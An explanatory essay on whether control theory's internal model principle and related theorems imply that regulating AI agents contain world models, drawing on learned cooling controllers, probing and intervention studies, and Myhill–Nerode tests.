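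This is easy to miss because "world model" has several meanings. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use the term for predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. The theorem concerns only the transition probabilities, whereas each system listed is a separate piece of software that someone can run.

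### Rebuilding the abstract principle

A forum proposal from 2026 applies the idea of recoverability to Wonham's abstract internal model principle. As before, α updates the joint state x, and γ picks out the controller's part of it. The outsider doesn't know α, but can find out which state the controller would move to from any joint state. Call this plan(x). Since the controller carries out its plan, the true rule must satisfy

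γ(α(x)) = plan(x).

The outsider can therefore rule out every transition from x to a state x′ whose controller part isn't plan(x). The proposal defines the controller's internal model as the set of transitions that remain. If only one transition remains from each x, the controller's plans determine the dynamics of the whole system.

The finite four-step example has 36 joint states, so an outsider with no information must treat all 36 as possible successors of each state. Knowing the planned value of ŵ reduces these to four, one for each position of w. If the outsider also knows that the four states with ŵ = w form a forward-closed set, only one possible successor remains for each of those states, and together these successors give the exosystem's rule J. For a controller that is permanently off, plan(x) is always the same and rules out nothing.

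This definition improves on Wonham's by also covering states with a nonzero error and by allowing a controller to contain a partial model. But the two unconnected clocks still satisfy it. An outsider who knows how one clock moves and that the two always agree can work out how both move, although neither clock regulates the other.

The proposal describes this as a definition and not yet a theorem, since the equation above only restates that the controller follows its plan and doesn't require the controller to achieve anything. A theorem would have to show that more effective controllers leave fewer transitions open, just as the error bound of Richens and colleagues shrinks when an agent succeeds at longer goals.

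## Do the theorems apply to AI systems that regulate?

Papers about AI agents often cite the internal model principle as a reason to expect world models in AI. *Business World Model* (2026) cites Conant and Ashby and Francis and Wonham, and describes their results as very close to the intuition that "good control requires an internal predictive model". The precise claim is that any AI system that regulates robustly must have an internal representation of its environment's dynamics that it could use to predict the consequences of its actions.

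Other researchers doubt this. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) say they think Conant and Ashby's theorem has little relevance to neural networks, because its premises are "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings". Virgo and colleagues note that researchers in artificial life have built many agents that seem to do their tasks without an internal model.

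### The principle as a selection theorem

A selection theorem lets us infer what is inside a system from the fact that training or evolution selected it for some behavior. Alfred Harwood, a researcher in agent foundations, examined whether the abstract internal model principle is such a theorem. The hoped-for result is that a strong optimizer contains a world model, a search process and some representation of what it values. Harwood concluded that the principle falls short because its conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for behaving like an agent, and he proposed seven improvements. The table restates these improvements as gaps and compares each with Richens and colleagues' theorem about agents that pursue many goals.

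| Gap in the abstract principle | In the theorem about many goals |
|---|---|
| The controller must run on its own while all is well | The agent observes its environment at every step |
| A mere correlation with the environment is enough | Partly closed: the agent sees the present state, but a fixed policy would go on encoding the old dynamics if they changed |
| Systems that control nothing can meet the conditions | The agent must succeed at many demanding goals |
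| The model covers only good states | The model covers every action in every state |
| Success has no degrees | The agent may fall short of the best policy by a stated fraction |
| Everything is deterministic | Transitions have probabilities |
| The controller need not act | Success depends on the agent's actions |

One selection theorem covers world models that an outsider can recover, but it assumes that the system is competent at many goals, not that it is a regulator. The theorem also leaves out the search process.

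*What Capable Agents Must Know*, by Aran Nayebi, weakens the competence assumption further. The agent only has to do well on average, it may choose at random, and it may see only part of its environment. One of the theorems concerns memory. Suppose two different pasts end with the same thermometer reading, but the room will warm up with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other, and the agent has to bet on whether it will. If the agent's memory is the same after both pasts, it has to bet the same way after both. Always betting on warming wins 90% of the time after one past and 10% after the other, whereas the best bets would win 90% of the time after both. Averaged over the two pasts, the agent therefore wins 44% less often than it could, and choosing at random doesn't help. Any agent that does better on such pairs must remember which past occurred.

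The theorem applies only to distinctions that the tasks test. Nayebi requires the tests to include enough confident bets of both kinds, because otherwise an agent that always gave the same answer could score well without predicting anything.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) returns to agents with a single goal. The environment has n states and m actions, and the agent's policy picks one action for each state. If we know nothing about the transition probabilities in advance, learning which policy is optimal gives us exactly n·log₂ m bits of information about them. For example, with three states and two actions there are eight policies. Each is equally likely to be optimal, because relabeling the actions turns an environment that favors one policy into an equally likely environment that favors another. Learning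 which policy is optimal therefore gives us log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which is very little information about transition probabilities that consist of 12 independent numbers.

A policy that always takes the first action also gives three bits of information about the environment, since it shows that the first action is best in every state. This information lies in the match between the fixed policy and the environment for which someone selected it, so no part of the agent has to keep track of anything. Harwood and colleagues accordingly make no claim about the form a world model takes inside the agent.

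### A learned controller for a data center

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for the air-cooling units in a large commercial data center. Every two to five minutes, it receives about 80 numbers, including the temperatures in the aisles between the server racks, and sets the fan speed and water valve of each unit, which makes 22 commands in a room with 11 units. The controller learned from the logs of older controllers because experimenting in a working data center is too risky. In 2,000 hours of tests, it saved 14–21% of the cooling energy and violated no safety limits. This is unusually good evidence for the field, since *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from real deployments of learned cooling controllers lags behind the algorithms.

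The controller regulates well by any practical standard, but it meets the premises of the internal model principle only loosely or not at all.

The premise of an exosystem comes closest to holding. Zhan and colleagues treat the servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming water as external factors, because the cooling units can't control them. But the warm water that leaves the units goes back to the chillers, so the controller may slightly affect the water the units later receive. The servers' load also depends on what people use them for, which follows no fixed rule. An AI agent that works with people influences far more of its environment, because people respond to what it does.

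Zero error isn't the aim. For each sensor in a cold aisle, the training objective includes a penalty proportional to

ln(1 + exp(T − ρ)),

where T is the measured temperature and ρ is the safety threshold. Three degrees below the threshold the logarithm is 0.05, at the threshold it is 0.69, and one degree above it is 1.31. No temperature counts as exactly right. The objective also penalizes the cube of each fan's speed, so the controller has a reason to let the room warm up when this is safe.

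The controller also does not run on its own when the error is zero, because it reads the external factors directly at every step, as a feedforward compensator does. Learned controllers for electronics also receive more than the error. The agent in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Control Strategy with Direct Gate Control for Buck Converters* (2025) controls a circuit that lowers a voltage, and receives the voltage error, the current and the switch's position for the last ten steps. The other readings still vary when the error is zero.

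Networks with memory come somewhat closer to this premise. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) studies recurrent policies, whose internal state carries over from step to step. Once such a policy has adapted to its task, its internal state settles into a closed loop and returns to it after the experimenters disturb either the environment or the network. This resembles Wonham's attractor. But a repetitive environment could drive a network around such a loop even if the network could not generate the loop on its own. One could test for this by holding the network's inputs fixed at a moment when the policy is performing its task well and checking whether the loop continues. The four-step controller would pass this test, since it keeps cycling when its error is held at zero.

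The linear theorem also requires exact regulation to continue under every small change in the plant. The data center tests show only that temperatures stayed within limits under the changes that occurred. Even an integrator is robust only within the range of its equipment, because a motor or hydraulic drive stops following commands beyond its physical limit (*Physical AI*, 2026).

Determinism fails as well, since server loads fluctuate unpredictably and sensors are noisy. The noise objection to Wonham's theorem therefore applies in full.

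Zhan and colleagues describe the policy as a function of the current readings. If we assume it has no memory of its own, we can draw the following conclusions from its success under the various notions of a model.

| Notion | What follows about the cooling controller |
|---|---|
| p-copy, generator, faithful copy | Nothing, because their theorems need exact regulation and error feedback |
| Output-driven model, behavioral inclusion | Nothing, because the temperatures don't settle to an exact target |
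| Function of the state | Its commands are a function of the readings, as for any policy without memory or randomness |
| Homomorphic image | A trivial one, with a single state |
| Output-preserving quotient | Nothing until an engineer has a model of the room from which to calculate it |
| Consistent beliefs | One unchanging belief, that the room is in a state from which it will stay within limits |
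| Recoverable transition probabilities | Nothing, because success at one objective doesn't show competence at many goals |

Yet the system was built around a world model in the ordinary AI sense. Zhan and colleagues first trained a network to predict how the room's state changes after a given command. A second part predicts the same change backward in time, and training penalizes any disagreement between the two. They then used this network's encoding of states and commands to learn the policy. We know about the model from its designers' description and could not have inferred it from the energy savings alone.

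### Learned controllers that leave an error

The principle is more useful as advice to engineers who need zero error. As with the thermostat, proportional control leaves a lasting error. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that settles below its target speed when climbing a slope.

Learned controllers often have the same problem of a lasting error. In *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022), Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid attribute it to imperfect approximation and limited training time, and note that most reinforcement learning algorithms favor networks without memory. They gave the network a second set of outputs, fed these to an integrator, and added the integrator's total to the ordinary commands. This reduced the lasting error by up to 52% in their two applications, a grid-connected power inverter and an electric motor drive.

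The internal model principle explains why the integrator helps, but a true integrator would have removed a constant error completely. One likely reason for the remainder is that the network, and not the error itself, drives the integrator. Suppose the network's output is slightly off, so that the thermostat's rule becomes

u(t+1) = u(t) + e(t) − 0.1.

The command stops changing when e = 0.1, so this error persists. At zero error, the controller now lowers its command by 0.1 at each step instead of holding it constant, so its internal model of a constant is slightly wrong. A learned regulator can therefore contain an integrator and still fail the condition that the theorem places on the whole controller.

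*A Data-Driven Optimal Control Architecture for Grid-Connected Power Converters* (2025) also inserts integrators, so its controller optimizes changes in the commands rather than the commands themselves. In *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters* (2026), Yang, Cui and colleagues call steady-state errors "inherent in model-free agents" and instead address them mainly through the reward, although Weber and colleagues had argued that reward design alone isn't enough. Yang and colleagues then compressed the policy into a small network and validated it on kilowatt-level hardware.

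### Decoding the environment's state

Because a network's success at regulation is such weak evidence of what it contains, researchers also examine its internals. Most of this work concerns language models and game-playing networks. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it is contested whether language models have world models, and Yann LeCun holds that models that generate text one token at a time lack them in principle.

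The usual method is probing. A researcher records a network's activations, the numbers that it computes on the way to its output, and trains a simple function, often a linear one, to read some fact about the world from them. Li and colleagues turn this into a definition. When the world is in state w, let Z(w) be the resulting activations. The network contains a world model if there are simple functions g and φ with

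g(Z(w)) = φ(w),

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world. The restriction to simple functions matters, because without it one could choose any g and define φ to match. It also excludes groupings like the one Thobani needed for the rock, unless a simple rule describes them.

Li and colleagues call φ(w) a kind of homomorphic image, but their equation contains no update rule, so a readout of "morning" or "afternoon" would count as one. Decoding therefore tests for a map between states, which is a weaker condition than a homomorphic image in Baltieri and colleagues' sense. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work.

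The best-known result is about Othello. According to *From Tokens to States* (2026), a linear probe recovers the whole board with over 99% accuracy, although the network receives only lists of moves. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) lists similar work on chess, checkers and mazes.

A successful probe can still be uninformative if the input already contains the answer. Suppose a network receives the last two values of the four-step disturbance, (v(t), v(t−1)), which are exactly w. A probe would find the exosystem's full state in the activations even if the network had only passed its input along. For a smooth system with n variables, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are usually enough to reconstruct the state. A probe could therefore recover a great deal from the converter agent's ten steps of readings before the network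 has computed anything. For this reason, Li and colleagues count a world model as learned only if the same kind of probe fails on the raw input. Language models have been found to encode geography and dates, but Li and colleagues ask for more work before anyone calls that model learned, because simple statistics about which words occur together already contain some of this structure.

The disturbance can also be readable from the controller's output. Li and colleagues call a world model emergent if a simple function can't recover it from the output. In a regulator with a known gain, the command has to cancel the disturbance, so finding the disturbance in the activations only confirms that the controller regulates. In the four-step controller at g = 1, w₁ is the current command, but w₂ doesn't appear in it. Finding w₂ would be better evidence, because the next command depends on it.

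A regulator may also store something other than the environment's state. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026) shows that a recurrent controller's hidden state can be read as the gradient of its value function, meaning how the best achievable result would change if the environment's state changed slightly. For a thermostat, this would be how much a slightly warmer room would help, not how warm the room is. When Leeftink and colleagues trained networks toward this quantity, the hidden states held information about it that a linear probe couldn't get from the environment's state alone, and the networks controlled simulated humanoid robots better. Someone looking for a map of the environment could miss such a variable or mistake it for a map.

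### Changing the activations

Decoding a fact with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. The network might hold a world model in one group of activations and compute its output from another, like the oscillator with the unplugged heater. To test whether the network uses the fact, experimenters edit the activations that encode it and check whether the output changes accordingly.

In 2017, Radford and colleagues studied a network that predicted the next character of a product review, and found a single neuron that tracked the review's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when they fixed the neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. Li and colleagues count this as a causal world model of one aspect of the output. They reserve "causally complete" for a model that determines the output entirely, and think it unlikely that anyone will find one in a system like ChatGPT.

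*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the method to an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. The agent learned without an explicit model of the game, so the study bears on a question left open by Richens and colleagues' experiments, which used model-based agents. Probes identified patterns in the agent's memory that correspond to its intended moves and pushes. In levels built with a shortcut, the experimenters wrote patterns for a worse route into the memory, and the agent formed and carried out the worse plan. This result is the most relevant of these to a regulator, because the patterns encode future actions and the agent acts on them. The study tests for plans, but not for a full table of what each action would do.

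The same restraint is needed with the Othello network, whose predicted moves changed when Li and colleagues intervened on its encoding of the board. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts this as evidence that the network acquired a representation of the board and uses it for prediction. But it rejects the AI researcher Andrew Ng's further inference that the network has a degree of understanding. A system may reason well with a model it has acquired and still be unable to acquire another one in a particular way.

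Even the Othello network uses its internal model of the board only part of the time. Li and colleagues report that closer studies also found brittle heuristics, and they suspect that many networks combine such heuristics with a world model. They expect general-purpose systems to have at most "local" world models, which explain the output only for some inputs.

### Do the right histories merge?

A model should also treat two histories alike if they lead to the same situation, and differently if they don't. The Myhill–Nerode theorem from automata theory makes this exact. Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are possible after both, and the smallest automaton that describes the system has one state for each class of equivalent histories. This is close to what the observer algorithm finds for a quotient, except that we start from sequences instead of states.

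A network can score well and still merge histories incorrectly. For the 24-hour clock that chimes only at noon, a network that always predicts silence is right 23 times out of 24, but it merges all 24 hours into one state, while the correct quotient has 24 states. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues used the Myhill–Nerode theorem to test generative models for errors of this kind. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), they found that models can do well on standard diagnostics even when their implied picture of the world is highly incoherent.

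This doesn't contradict Nayebi's theorem about memory. Standard scores may give little weight to the distinctions that a network misses, as with the single chime, and the theorem then doesn't require the network to make them. If half of all questions were about the hour before noon, a network that always predicted silence would do badly.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a related test, the inductive bias probe. The researcher specifies a world model, which assigns a state to each input history, then gives the network a small new task whose answers depend only on that state. If the network organizes histories by state, what it learns from one should carry over to others that end in the same state. The probe tests how the network generalizes, without examining its activations.

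Video generators can also produce output that looks good without having a model of the world they depict. *Agentic World Modeling* describes a 2025 benchmark with 350 prompts and 67,000 human labels. All 14 leading video models tested on it violated constraints of the world they depicted. Another study from that year found that video generators, even when scaled up, imitate similar cases from their training data instead of learning general physical principles.

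*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) tests agents only by their behavior. An agent first explores an environment without any reward, then faces a challenge in an altered version, such as detecting that the dynamics have changed. Success is evidence of knowledge that goes beyond one task, which Richens and colleagues' notion requires, but it doesn't show whether the agent stores that knowledge as a map, a set of rules or something else.

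### What a safety case would need

Some safety conclusions don't require a world model. To trust a cooling controller to stay within its limits under familiar loads, an operator needs a long record of tests and evidence that the loop is stable. If the loop is linear and the disturbances belong to a known class, the p-copy condition also guarantees exact regulation, even after changes in the plant that leave the loop stable.

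Predicting what an agent will do under new conditions requires much more, and Harwood and colleagues give this as a motive for their work. Suppose the operator moves half of the servers to another room. To predict what the agent will do, the operator would need its expectations about commands and temperatures it has never encountered. Neither the rule J nor a decoded present state includes these. Recovered transition probabilities would provide them, but only if the agent acts on those probabilities and they still hold after the move. If the agent's world model is local, it may fall back on heuristics when conditions change. If the old model no longer fits, the operator must also know whether the agent can learn a new one.

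*What Capable Agents Must Know* suggests how an outsider could measure such expectations. A simple bet shows only whether the agent considers an event more likely than not. To find the probability, we let the agent choose between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and we vary that chance. As in the greenhouse example, we look for the point where the agent switches. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an agent that always chooses best, the typical error is at most 0.05.

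To read an agent's plans, we need to find a representation of its future actions and show that the agent uses it. The box-pushing study did this for one small agent. Finding an accurate map of the environment isn't enough, because we can't infer the agent's next action from the environment alone. If a probe finds no plan, the agent may still have one encoded in a form that the probe can't read.

Accident investigators would also want to know what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently, which is a stronger requirement still. Nayebi proves that even exact transition probabilities don't generally determine this. Suppose two backup fans each start half the time, and the agent chose the first, which failed. If both fans depend on the same faulty fuse, the second would have failed too. If they fail independently, the second would have had a 50% chance of starting.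 The transition probabilities for each choice are the same in both cases, so an agent could be optimal for every goal that depends on them and still not know whether the second fan would have started.
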